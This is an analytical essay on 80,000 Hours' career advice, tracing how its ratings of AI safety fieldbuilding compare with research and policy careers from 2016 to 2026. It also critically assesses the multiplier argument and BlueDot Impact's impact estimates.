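# 80,000 Hours on AI safety fieldbuilding versus direct research and policy careers

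## How 80,000 Hours rates careers, and where fieldbuilding stands in 2026

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It runs a website, a podcast, a video channel and a job board, advises people one to one, and helps employers find candidates. The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, though its audience is now much wider than the movement. In an undated job advertisement, 80,000 Hours says it has reached over 10 million readers through its website, has about 600,000 newsletter subscribers and has advised more than 6,000 people individually.

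80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI, because it believed that most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career now involve the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In a May 2026 strategy statement, it named dangers including AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among a few people, and biological threats that AI makes easier to create. It aims its advice at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, whom it describes as "unusually high in ability". It says its priorities would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

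AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes direct work, which is the research or policy work itself, and fieldbuilding, which develops the talent and infrastructure that direct work needs. In technical research, an engineer might devise and run tests for dangerous behaviour in existing AI models, which is typical of the empirical work in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. In policy, a committee aide in the US Congress might help write an AI bill, one of the roles in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. A fieldbuilder might run the fellowship that trained both the engineer and the aide.

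Funders tend to call fieldbuilding by an older term, capacity-building. The main funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also the largest funder of AI safety. It filed its grants to 80,000 Hours under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so it classes 80,000 Hours itself as a fieldbuilding organisation. Those grants include $6.6 million of general support in October 2024.

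### How a rating comes about

80,000 Hours says a career's impact depends on how pressing the problem is, how much the career path could contribute to solving it, and how well a particular person would do in that path. It judges how pressing a problem is by its importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on it). It thinks AI rates well on all three because the stakes may include human extinction, the laws and institutions around AI are still taking shape, and a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues.

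The judgement about the person, called personal fit, is how well someone is likely to do in a career compared with others in it. 80,000 Hours can't assess each reader's fit through its website, so its published ratings cover the problem and the path and are conditional on fit. *Top career paths*, its list of the highest-impact careers it knows of, advises readers to begin with a broad set of promising options and then choose by fit.

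80,000 Hours publishes these judgements in three places. Problem profiles explain how pressing a world problem is and how to work on it. Career reviews each cover a single career and include a rating, such as "Recommended", and a note on how deeply 80,000 Hours investigated the career. The list of top paths contains a couple of dozen careers, with links to the reviews.

Most of the inputs to 80,000 Hours' career ratings are opinions. According to its *Research process and principles*, staff read the academic literature where there is any, consult domain experts, and draw on the organisation's own careers advisors, who speak to over a thousand people a year. For its most central positions, including the choice of top paths, 80,000 Hours surveys domain experts and generalist advisors who share its values. A "point person" gathers these views and works out an institutional position without using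 a formula, and the website director makes the final editorial decision. The organisation tries to quantify key factors, but it considers the resulting models too uncertain to follow blindly.

A member of the EA movement complained about this procedure in an online forum thread, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. The user noted that the rankings probably have a lot of influence, since 58% of about 3,480 respondents to a 2022 survey of the movement called 80,000 Hours an important factor in their getting involved. The user asked how the rankings are produced, including whether they aggregate personal ratings and, if so, whose ratings and with what weights.

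The website director replied that there is no voting system. Staff and outside advisors give their personal rankings in surveys, which 80,000 Hours does not publish, and the director decides how to combine the rankings, so the director's own views have an outsized influence. The previous list is the starting point. Earlier versions of the site gave problems numerical scores, but 80,000 Hours dropped them because they had not really been driving its views and suggested a precision it did not have.

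The reply makes clear who decides, but outsiders still can't tell how much any one placement reflects the advisors' views and how much it reflects the director's. The same is true of the 2026 list, which also has no published survey results. Readers can check the argument in a career review, but they have much less information about why one path gets a special label and the one next to it does not.

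80,000 Hours says that most of its advisors share its basic worldview, and that it would probably struggle to find out if this worldview were deeply mistaken. People usually become experts in a subject because they think it matters, so 80,000 Hours expects experts to overrate their own subjects. It corrects for this with its own judgement and the views of generalists further from the field.

That correction is hard to apply to fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, bases part of its case on conversations with leaders in the field, including people who run fieldbuilding programmes, and cites 80,000 Hours itself as an example of fieldbuilding. Another of its reviews, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, discloses that it includes interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours' primary funder and the author's former employer. Agreement among 80,000 Hours,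 its advisors and its funder is therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion from people with no stake in fieldbuilding, though the ratings may well be right.

### Ratings and labels in 2026

80,000 Hours rates AI safety fieldbuilding "Recommended", meaning that it may be the best way for people well suited to the career to have a social impact. It gives technical research the same rating with the same explanation. Its newer reviews split up policy careers, so they give no single rating for policy, but *Technical governance*, which covers jobs that bring technical knowledge into policy, and the review of US government work both give a rating of "Recommended".

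80,000 Hours rates advocacy lower. *AI safety advocacy*, which covers lobbying, coalition-building and public campaigns, rates the career "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent" and explains that it will be the best option for some people if their fit is "especially good". "Recommended" also assumes a well-suited reader, so the two ratings differ in how good the fit has to be. The bar is probably higher for advocacy because of problems the review describes. Advocates can rarely tell whether they caused an outcome, clumsy advocacy can damage its own cause, and the job market is small. A shortage of people or money evidently does not guarantee the better rating, since the review also cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

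The verbal ratings therefore do not place fieldbuilding above technical research or government work, and neither do the superlatives in the text. 80,000 Hours calls fieldbuilding "one of the most important career paths" for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, but also writes that technical research "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do". The research review was mostly written in 2023 and relies on a 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on technical approaches, so comparing the two statements partly means comparing what the organisation thought in different years.

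What does set fieldbuilding apart is a label on the list of top paths. In June 2026 80,000 Hours had 24 entries on that list and marked six of them "Key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations, which means senior management and operations jobs at nonprofits that want to grow
- technical governance

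Technical research, AI policy and strategy research, AI policy in the US government, and advocacy all appeared without the label. The table shows the label beside the verbal ratings for the AI careers.

| Career | Verbal rating | Depth of investigation | "Key bottleneck" in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety fieldbuilding | Recommended | In-depth | Yes |
| Grantmaking for AI safety | Recommended | In-depth | Yes, as "Grantmaking" |
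| Scaling organisations | Recommended | In-depth | Yes |
| Technical governance | Recommended | In-depth | Yes |
| AI safety technical research | Recommended | Medium-depth | No |
| AI policy in the US government | Recommended | Medium-depth | No |
| AI safety advocacy | Sometimes recommended | In-depth | No |

The depth of investigation describes how much work went into a review. It doesn't indicate how good the career is, as the advocacy row shows.

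80,000 Hours does not define "Key bottleneck" on the list. It most naturally means that a lack of suitable people in these jobs holds back progress elsewhere, and the reviews of the marked AI careers all describe such a lack. If so, the label shows where one more good person would help most at present, rather than which kind of work matters most overall. The label covers both work that supports other people's work, such as fieldbuilding, grantmaking and scaling organisations, and direct work in technical governance, which may involve designing a test for AI models or working out how to enforce an export control on chips.

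Fieldbuilding is first on the page, almost certainly because the list is alphabetical within groups. The six marked entries start with the four that already had their own page, in alphabetical order from AI safety fieldbuilding to US electoral politics, followed by two listed as "Coming soon", also in alphabetical order. The unmarked entries follow the same pattern, from AI hardware to research management and then three more listed as "Coming soon". As late as September 2025, 80,000 Hours still described its top paths as roughly ranked by expected impact, but in the 2026 list only the label ranks one entry above another.

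By August, 80,000 Hours had published the reviews that were missing in June, which covered scaling organisations, technical governance, policy research and US government work. In September, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed fieldbuilding, technical research, advocacy and grantmaking together under "AI-focused career paths", without bottleneck labels. The menu is only a set of links, so it isn't evidence that 80,000 Hours had either withdrawn or kept the labels.

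The fieldbuilding review's advice goes further than its rating. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who would do well in research or policy should consider fieldbuilding too, and reports that many who left promising careers in those areas did more good as fieldbuilders. Its reasons are that a fieldbuilder can enable many hours of other people's work and that too few qualified people apply. It makes an exception for people with outstanding prospects in direct work, who may also build the field from there, for instance by training students.

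### What counts as fieldbuilding

That advice covers a lot of work because 80,000 Hours defines fieldbuilding broadly. The definition includes activities such as fellowships, introductory courses, career guidance, university groups, conferences and shared offices, but also grantmaking, public communication (such as its own podcast) and managing technical researchers. Those last three have their own entries on the list of top paths, where public communication is called "Public thought leadership", but of the three only grantmaking carries the label.

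Under the 2026 review, someone who manages a group of safety researchers, keeps their projects on schedule and comments on their drafts is a fieldbuilder and works in a key bottleneck. The job also fits 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, which covers programme and research managers and has the same label. "Research management", the entry that fits the job best, has no label. Someone who runs a fellowship likewise belongs under both fieldbuilding and scaling organisations. The six labelled paths therefore overlap, and adding up the shortages they represent would count some jobs twice.

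The definition also affects how easy the path looks to enter. 80,000 Hours tells prospective fieldbuilders that they need no specific experience or credentials. That is plausible for someone starting a student group, but the same review also counts grantmaking as fieldbuilding, and 80,000 Hours warns that even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get without both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience. 80,000 Hours is also looking for people who have already managed teams or complex projects, preferably in a fast-growing organisation. The reported shortage of fieldbuilders would therefore mean something different for a recent graduate than for a former chief operating officer.

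Some employers do both policy research and fieldbuilding, which further blurs the boundary between the two. One is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists as a suggested employer. Its fellowship is also one of the examples in the fieldbuilding review.

80,000 Hours treats AI safety fieldbuilding as separate from effective altruism fieldbuilding, which means enlarging the community of people who try to do as much good as they can, whatever problem they choose. The June list gives effective altruism fieldbuilding its own path, with no bottleneck label, and the September menu puts it under "Other top paths", outside the AI-focused group. Organising a general EA student group is therefore still among the top careers 80,000 Hours lists, but its special emphasis in 2026 is on organising AI safety groups.

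## How the advice changed from the mid-2010s to 2026

Before 2026, 80,000 Hours had no separate path for AI safety fieldbuilding. It discussed similar work under advocacy, support roles or building the EA community, and usually placed it after research and policy. But the idea that people can do more good by getting others to do good dates back to the organisation's founding.

Benjamin Todd, who led 80,000 Hours for ten years, described its beginnings to his colleague Robert Wiblin on an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June 2022. In February 2011, Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill gave a talk on which careers do the most good. MacAskill argued for earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Todd then argued that other options could be better still, including research, government policy and advocacy, where a person could act as a "multiplier" for others.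 He thought perhaps six of the 20 to 25 people in the audience completely changed their careers afterwards, and a few of them helped start the organisation.

Todd used the same reasoning in 2012, when he chose 80,000 Hours over finance and academia because he expected to get more than one other person to give. He also said that one reason for starting 80,000 Hours was to have an organisation focused on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He was recalling this a decade later, but his account suggests that 80,000 Hours was doing something close to fieldbuilding well before it featured such work prominently in its AI advice.

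### Research first, 2016 to 2017

80,000 Hours announced a problem profile on AI in April 2016 with a short post, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. The post described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's goals in line with human intentions. It did not mention recruiting or training other people.

Wiblin wrote a fuller profile in 2017, when he estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem. He set out five ways to help, in this order:

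1. technical research
2. strategy and policy, both as a researcher and in government
3. complementary roles, such as project management, communications and accounting at research organisations
4. advocacy and capacity building
5. earning to give

Wiblin did not call the order a ranking, but he was most enthusiastic about technical research. He wrote that the field had more money than it could use and too few researchers, so people who might be good at research could do enormous good there. His rough test of fit was whether a reader could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar subject. The surplus of money also explains why earning to give came last.

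Wiblin suggested advocacy and capacity building to people who were "relatively strong on social skills" and might do more by persuading others to work on the problem or fund it. They would usually do this from a job at a research organisation, or by joining and growing the EA movement. He thought people outside research and policy could probably spend only a fraction of their time on this work. He also warned that sensational or technically ignorant advocacy could make the issue look less credible.

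Advocacy probably came fourth largely because Wiblin saw it mostly as something to do alongside another job, whereas he saw research and policy as full-time careers. The risk of doing harm can't be the main reason, because he had the same worry about policy, which came second. For example, someone who promoted the strategic value of AI without stressing cooperation might encourage an arms race.

Much of what 80,000 Hours now calls fieldbuilding was in third place, under complementary roles. Wiblin's example was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He more than doubled the institute's funding and helped it grow from 5 to 16 staff while its director was writing a book. Wiblin thought people underrated such jobs because the work was less visible. Even his example for advocacy was mostly about building an organisation. Niel Bowerman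 gave up plans for a career in climate policy, became the same institute's assistant director and helped raise £3 million, which allowed it to hire more researchers.

Wiblin already valued people who made research organisations larger and better run. In his profile, he wrote much less about bringing new people into the field and did not suggest running courses or fellowships as a job, although these are among the main examples of fieldbuilding in 2026.

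Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours was itself recruiting on a large scale. According to Todd, a team of about five increased the website's traffic from roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million visits a year between 2014 and 2017. Surveys of the EA movement often found that more new people discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours than through any other route, and Todd thought much of the organisation's impact had come from this.

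### Priority paths, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018, 80,000 Hours introduced ten priority paths in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*. AI policy came first and technical safety research second. None of the ten was about building the field of AI safety. The closest was "work in effective altruist organisations", which came fourth, between grantmaking and operations management.

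80,000 Hours summarised the list for an EA forum in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* and warned that all the paths were extremely competitive. It also advised readers to look for the "key bottlenecks" in the problems they cared about, then look for careers that would relieve them. The phrase "key bottlenecks", which became a label in 2026, was already part of the method, but readers had to find the bottlenecks themselves.

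In August 2020, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which careers people undervalued and published the answers as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*. One answer was to meet a need in the EA community, and 80,000 Hours especially recommended organising student and local groups. It noted that readers could do this part-time while learning about other areas, and admitted that it might be biased because it was part of the community.

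The 2020 list also included managing researchers and working as a personal assistant to someone very productive. 80,000 Hours estimated that a highly talented assistant might make such a person 10% more productive, and so have a tenth as much impact as that person. It said its own strategy was to help others do more good. Yet it gave research management as an example of a career that would typically do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally in both. In 2026, it counted managing safety researchers as fieldbuilding and called fieldbuilding a key bottleneck.

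Judging by an AI-generated abstract, the 2021 edition, *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far*, kept the broad categories of 2018: research, government and policy, work at effective nonprofits, using an unusual strength where someone needs it, and earning to give. The abstract gives no ranking of these categories.

### Two views from 2022

80,000 Hours replaced Wiblin's profile in August 2022 with a much longer one by Benjamin Hilton. In his summary of it, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Hilton listed technical, strategy and policy research first, then putting good policies into practice, and then "complementary roles" such as operations management, journalism and earning to give. The summary did not mention fieldbuilding by name. Hilton wrote that the profile mainly represented his own views, although the website director and the chief executive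 broadly agreed with it, so some differences between the two profiles may come from the change of author.

In the comments on the summary, a reader asked why only about 300 people worked on AI safety after the EA movement had treated it as a priority for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he had counted only direct work, which excluded everyone at 80,000 Hours, though he thought people outside his count did a lot of relevant work. He also said a shortage of mentors was a bottleneck, because the field had hardly existed ten years earlier and had few senior people who could help others enter it. The summary's advice did not include this fieldbuilding problem.

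Wiblin also interviewed Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford University's EA group, for *Kuhan Jeyapragasan on effective altruism university groups*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in September 2022. Jeyapragasan had spent three summers doing research and was "fine" at it, but found community building a much better fit. Nearly all the experienced people in the movement whom Jeyapragasan consulted advised doing community building full-time. This is an early example of the move from research to fieldbuilding that 80,000 Hours now suggests, although Jeyapragasan's reasons included fit and enjoyment as well as impact.

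The interview was more cautious than the 2026 review in some ways. Wiblin brought up a complaint that student groups counted the committed members they produced, and so drifted into trying to convert people. Jeyapragasan agreed that groups should help students think carefully instead of selling to them, and regretted putting too much effort into introductory programmes and too little into the most committed members. Wiblin had also heard that too many people might be going into group organising, but he cited a survey in which only 7.5% of New York University students had heard of effective altruism.

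When asked whether there was room for many more organisers, Jeyapragasan was keener on fieldbuilding for particular causes. One example was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that organisers in Cambridge ran for people who wanted to work on technical AI safety. Less than four years later, 80,000 Hours gave this kind of work its own career review. But Jeyapragasan was a guest on an episode meant for a small audience, so it doesn't show that the organisation already held this view in 2022.

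### From community building to AI safety fieldbuilding

In April 2024, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed "Helping build the effective altruism community" sixth among the top careers. The careers page had the same 11 paths from December 2023 to August 2024, according to a prediction-market page, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*. By September 2025, community building had fallen to eighth, as the table shows.

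| Career | 2018 | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy or governance | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| AI safety technical research | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Grantmaking | 3rd | 8th | 7th |
| EA organisations or community building | 4th | 6th | 8th |
| Operations management | 5th | 9th | 10th |

The positions are only roughly comparable. 80,000 Hours did not say that the 2018 order was a ranking, and the 2024 positions come from a menu. The September 2025 list was a ranking that held personal fit fixed, so by that ranking someone equally suited to every path would have done best to choose policy or technical research. Work that supports others had, if anything, moved down since 2018, partly because 80,000 Hours had added newer paths, such as information security and AI hardware, above it.

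In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a change in strategy. It wrote that it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but that artificial general intelligence now seemed plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people had limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled. It planned to identify gaps in work on AI and do more headhunting for jobs in that area. It would do less to build the broader EA community, and acknowledged that this would leave such work more neglected.

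One forum commenter objected that newer, smaller projects could not soon replace a trusted careers service that covered many causes, and that losing it would make it harder for people to find work on other problems. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had to decide how to use its limited time, and that its website did not reflect how urgent it considered AI. They disagreed about which causes to recruit for, but neither disputed that recruiting was valuable.

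The change did not immediately lower the official rating of EA community building. In September 2025, the 80,000 Hours page *Help build the effective altruism community* still called it a priority path and rated it "Recommended". By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had retitled the page *Effective altruism fieldbuilding* but kept the rating and almost all of the text.

80,000 Hours published Aaron Gertler's review of AI safety fieldbuilding in April 2026. It differs from Wiblin's advice on all the points that had made capacity building look like a sideline. Gertler treats fieldbuilding as a full-time career. He says people skills still matter, but so do technical fluency and versatility, and he quotes a colleague who advises people who would be good at almost anything to "do fieldbuilding". He still warns that it can backfire, for example by putting off capable people, but considers bad outcomes much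 rarer than good ones. Most importantly, he recommends it even to people who could do well in research or policy.

### Why the advice changed

Gertler argues for fieldbuilding as it is now and does not explain why the earlier advice was different. The explanations below therefore combine 80,000 Hours' stated reasons for its current view with inferences from the record. Two of the explanations depend on how much the field has grown.

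| Year | People working on AI safety | Money for AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | $3 million | Wiblin |
| 2017 | A few dozen, full-time | $9 million | 80,000 Hours, Wiblin |
| 2020 | | About $50 million | Hilton |
| 2022 | About 300 | | Hilton |
| 2025 | Over 1,000, full-time | Over $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone | 80,000 Hours, 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | | Over $1 billion planned by Coefficient Giving alone | 80,000 Hours |

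These figures are rough. The numbers of people come from estimates that use different definitions, and Hilton's 90% confidence interval for 2022 ran from about 100 to 1,500. Coefficient shared its 2025 total with 80,000 Hours privately. Still, the growth since 2017 is much too large to be explained by how the figures were counted.

80,000 Hours cites the growth in the field's staff as evidence that fieldbuilding works. It attributes part of the increase to public interest in AI, but doesn't think the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment and training. Wiblin had no such record to cite in 2017, although he credited non-technical people with helping to expand interest and funding. A larger field probably also makes training more practical, since it has more people who can teach and more jobs for those who finish. This is an inference, but it fits Hilton's remark about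 mentors.

Growth could also be a reason to do less fieldbuilding. One recruit added far more to a field of 50 people than to a field of 1,000, so recruiting might have been most valuable when 80,000 Hours emphasised it least. 80,000 Hours' partial answer is that the AI industry is growing even faster than AI safety in both money and staff, which would leave the field further behind despite its growth.

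80,000 Hours cites growth in funding most clearly in its advice on grantmaking. In a footnote to the fieldbuilding review, Gertler suggests that donations following a stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic could let organisations hire more people, which would make developing talent more valuable.

Funding alone can't explain the change, because Wiblin already thought in 2017 that the field had too much money and too few researchers. He concluded that capable people should become researchers, but the same shortage could have led him to recommend training researchers. Which conclusion is right depends mainly on how many good researchers one trainer can add. Funding per person has also grown much less than total funding. If "a few dozen" means about 35 people, the field had roughly $250,000 per person in 2017, compared with roughly $400,000 per person from Coefficient alone in 2025.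 Other funders would raise the later figure, and Coefficient's plans for 2026 would raise it much more, so funding explains the most recent change better than it explains the whole period.

The separation of AI safety from effective altruism (EA) is the explanation that best fits the timing of the change, though it is an inference. Hilton wrote in 2022 that AI safety was in effect a subset of EA, because people from the movement had started most AI safety organisations. While that was true, enlarging the movement was a reasonable way to enlarge the field, and Wiblin had recommended it for that purpose.

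80,000 Hours' main argument for building the EA community is that its members will switch to whichever problem turns out to be most urgent. That flexibility is less useful to an organisation that has already chosen a problem and thinks the decisive period may be only a few years away. Such an organisation has more reason to recruit for AI safety directly. 80,000 Hours published its review of how to do that about a year after it changed its focus.

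Comparing 80,000 Hours' lists suggests that part of fieldbuilding's rise comes from a broader definition. In 2017, capacity building mostly meant persuading people to work on or fund the problem, while jobs like Ó hÉigeartaigh's were in a different category. Grantmaking had its own path in 2018, and research management was outside the priority paths in 2020. The 2026 review puts all of this under fieldbuilding, so the "key bottleneck" of 2026 is a much wider category than the one ranked fourth in 2017.

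The definition does not explain the change in advice to people well suited to research or policy. Wiblin steered likely researchers towards research, and the September 2025 ranking favoured research and policy for someone who would be equally good at any path. Gertler asks the same people to consider fieldbuilding too.

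## The argument that fieldbuilding multiplies impact

80,000 Hours argues that a fieldbuilder may add several careers to AI safety, compared with a researcher's one. Matt Wage made an especially bold version of this argument in *The haste consideration* (2012), a post on the organisation's blog, claiming that two years of recruiting could do as much good as the rest of a person's career.

### The haste consideration

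Wage estimated that most people who went about it strategically could probably persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to become an effective altruist, and do so in less than two years. Suppose Anna can either do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as possible for the rest of her life, or spend the two years recruiting Ben, who is at least as effective as she is, and do nothing altruistic afterwards. Ben will do at least as much good as Anna would have done after the two years, so recruiting him is worth at least as much as the rest of her career.

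Wage anticipated the objection that Anna might recruit ten people later on. The reply is that Ben is by assumption at least as good as Anna at improving the world, including by recruiting, so he would do something at least as valuable. Wage concluded that the next two years, if used well, are plausibly worth more than all the years after them. Starting a career with a long period of study therefore has a major drawback.

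The argument is logically sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Anna has to find someone as effective as herself, and Wage assumes that Ben would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. If Ben would have joined three years later anyway, Anna has gained three years of his work rather than a whole career. Recruiting also achieves nothing unless someone eventually does direct work.

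Nine years later, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in the EA movement seemed to believe the argument any more. One reason was that movements stop growing once they have reached most of the people likely to join, so early recruiting only brings a movement to its full size sooner. Carey put the EA movement's growth at over 50% a year around 2010, but only about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020. A movement growing 50% a year doubles in less than two years, much as Wage's estimate would suggest, but one growing 10% a year takes more than seven. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* makes the same objection, but adds that a few extra years of a movement's existence could still matter.

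The objection is weaker for AI safety than Carey thought. Carey had seen similar patterns in AI safety, but according to Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field grew by roughly 40% a year, from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Reaching full size sooner would also matter a great deal if the most important decisions about AI came while the field was still growing.

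Carey also thought that individual recruiters run out of good prospects, because close friends are easier to persuade than anyone else. Carey's recruiting at university seemed to have done more good than Carey's direct work, but later recruiting seemed to have done less. It might therefore be best for some students to spend a month recruiting and others a year. An organisation that runs online courses can avoid this problem by reaching strangers who are already interested, though they are also more likely to enter the field without help.

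Carey's other worry was that recruits don't change their minds when their recruiters do. A commenter replied with an example in which a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work on a cause. The recruiter later decides that a different cause is ten times as valuable, and only a quarter of the recruits switch to it. That leaves half a year of work on the better cause, which is worth five years on the old one. Carey found this persuasive, but still thought recruits changed direction too rarely for recruiting to be a good response to uncertainty.

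### The BlueDot example

80,000 Hours makes a more modest argument in 2026. Someone who helps ten people find high-impact jobs is responsible for only a fraction of what they achieve, but the fractions may add up to more than one career. The total depends on what those people would have done otherwise. Fieldbuilders can also spread a skill across more work, as when a good researcher becomes a manager and influences dozens of projects.

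The review's main example is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours says BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven staff at the time.

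The simplest reading of "10%" is ten percentage points, which means about 100 of the 1,000 would be doing something else without BlueDot. If each person's chance instead rose by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, the number is about 91, so the ambiguity hardly matters. The bigger problem is that 80,000 Hours did not measure the 10%.

How low could the true figure be? Suppose all careers count equally and each of the seven staff gave up one career of direct work. BlueDot would then break even by adding seven careers, which is 0.7% of 1,000. But if a BlueDot graduate takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, and that applicant leaves the field, the field has gained nobody. The careers added are therefore

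1,000 × (share who joined because of BlueDot) × (1 − share of those who displaced someone equally good).

The table gives some results. They are illustrations of how the calculation works, and none of the percentages is an estimate.

| Joined because of BlueDot | Careers added if nobody is displaced | If half displace someone | If 90% displace someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
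| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 20 |

At 10%, BlueDot would still be above the break-even point if nine in ten of its recruits displaced someone. That point would rise from 0.7% to 3.5% if each staff member could have done five times as much direct work as a typical recruit. But staff have spent only a few years at BlueDot, not whole careers, which lowers the break-even point.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that its figure leaves out the work of course facilitators, as well as alumni who will later join or leave the field. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation had 20 staff, had raised $71 million and had trained over 10,000 people by November 2026. With 20 staff and the same 1,000 alumni, the break-even point would be 2%, before counting what else the money could have funded.

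These numbers are good evidence that BlueDot's staff chose well, but weaker evidence about fieldbuilding in general, because BlueDot is unusually successful. 80,000 Hours notes that university groups can easily collapse without strong organisers, and a person who starts a group that soon closes may add no careers to the field.

### Checking the example against BlueDot's data

The best check on the 10% is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which follows the 342 people admitted to one course. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. After searching online profiles and surveying alumni in January 2024, it counted 123 people working in the field. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. That majority makes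 up between 9% and 16% of the 123, so 10% looks reasonable.

The other 85 newcomers already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot says the course helped them do so sooner and better. If it saved each of them six months, it added about 43 years of work, or roughly one career. Helping people start sooner therefore adds little to the course's impact unless work in the next few years is worth much more than later work. The course cost about £440 per student. If 20 people joined the field because of it, the total cost was about £7,500 for each person who joined.

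BlueDot had no comparison group, though, so the figure of 20 is a judgement. Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some people who had no plans to work on AI safety at the start of that year might have become interested anyway.

The figure of nearly 1,000 alumni is also hard to reconcile with the same review's statement that just over 1,000 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, because together they would mean that almost everyone in the field had taken a BlueDot course. The most likely explanation is that the estimate of the field is too low. It comes from McAleese, who counted staff at organisations found in a search, and a commenter thought the search had missed dozens of organisations. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the field at about 2,000 full-time workers, and in October 2026 BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put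 it at two to three thousand.

BlueDot may also count its alumni generously. Its total of 123 for the 2022 course included the 18 people who were already in the field when they started, and it accepted online signs of "AI safety-motivated work" as evidence.

If BlueDot is right about the size of the field, between a third and a half of the people in it are BlueDot alumni. That is possible, but it suggests that a BlueDot course has become a normal step into AI safety, including for many people who would have entered the field without it.

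### Reported influence and counterfactual impact

80,000 Hours also relies on a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team questioned 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at research, policy and fieldbuilding organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In an open-ended question, the team asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path.

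Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and EA conferences at 12%. Respondents could have named a partner or their own curiosity instead, so this is good evidence that fieldbuilding mattered to many people who ended up in these careers.

Coefficient's survey is weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without fieldbuilding. A student might truthfully name a university group as a major influence even if they would otherwise have found the field through a podcast a year later. Coefficient also chose people who were already in the field or looked likely to enter it, so the survey provides little information about people who attended the same programmes and lost interest. And because the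 survey covered all catastrophic risks, some of the credit belongs to general EA fieldbuilding, which 80,000 Hours now treats as a separate career.

This gap appears in 80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Only 266 of them had taken a different job or course that they had at least a 30% chance of not taking without 80,000 Hours. Someone just above that threshold would probably have made the same change anyway.

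80,000 Hours has tried to measure its effect on careers for more than a decade. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) estimated that it had redirected at least 85 years of work over the following four years. It had used 13 years of staff time, plus money that could have paid for about five more, so it had influenced about five times as much labour as it had spent. This ratio doesn't measure impact, because moving someone to a new job helps only to the extent that the new job is better than the old one.

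By 2018, 80,000 Hours was scoring each career change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The score depended on how likely the change was to happen anyway and how much it increased the person's impact, and could be negative. A typical 100-point change was a move into a promising position in a priority path, while a 10-point change often meant roughly a 10% chance of making such a move. For the most valuable changes, staff wrote case studies and asked relevant organisations and donors to estimate the benefit. They lowered the scores of people who didn't follow through.

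This is a more serious attempt to measure counterfactual impact than asking people what influenced them, but it still depends on a lot of judgement. 80,000 Hours later tried a more elaborate measure. It took hundreds of hours to compile, and raters often disagreed.

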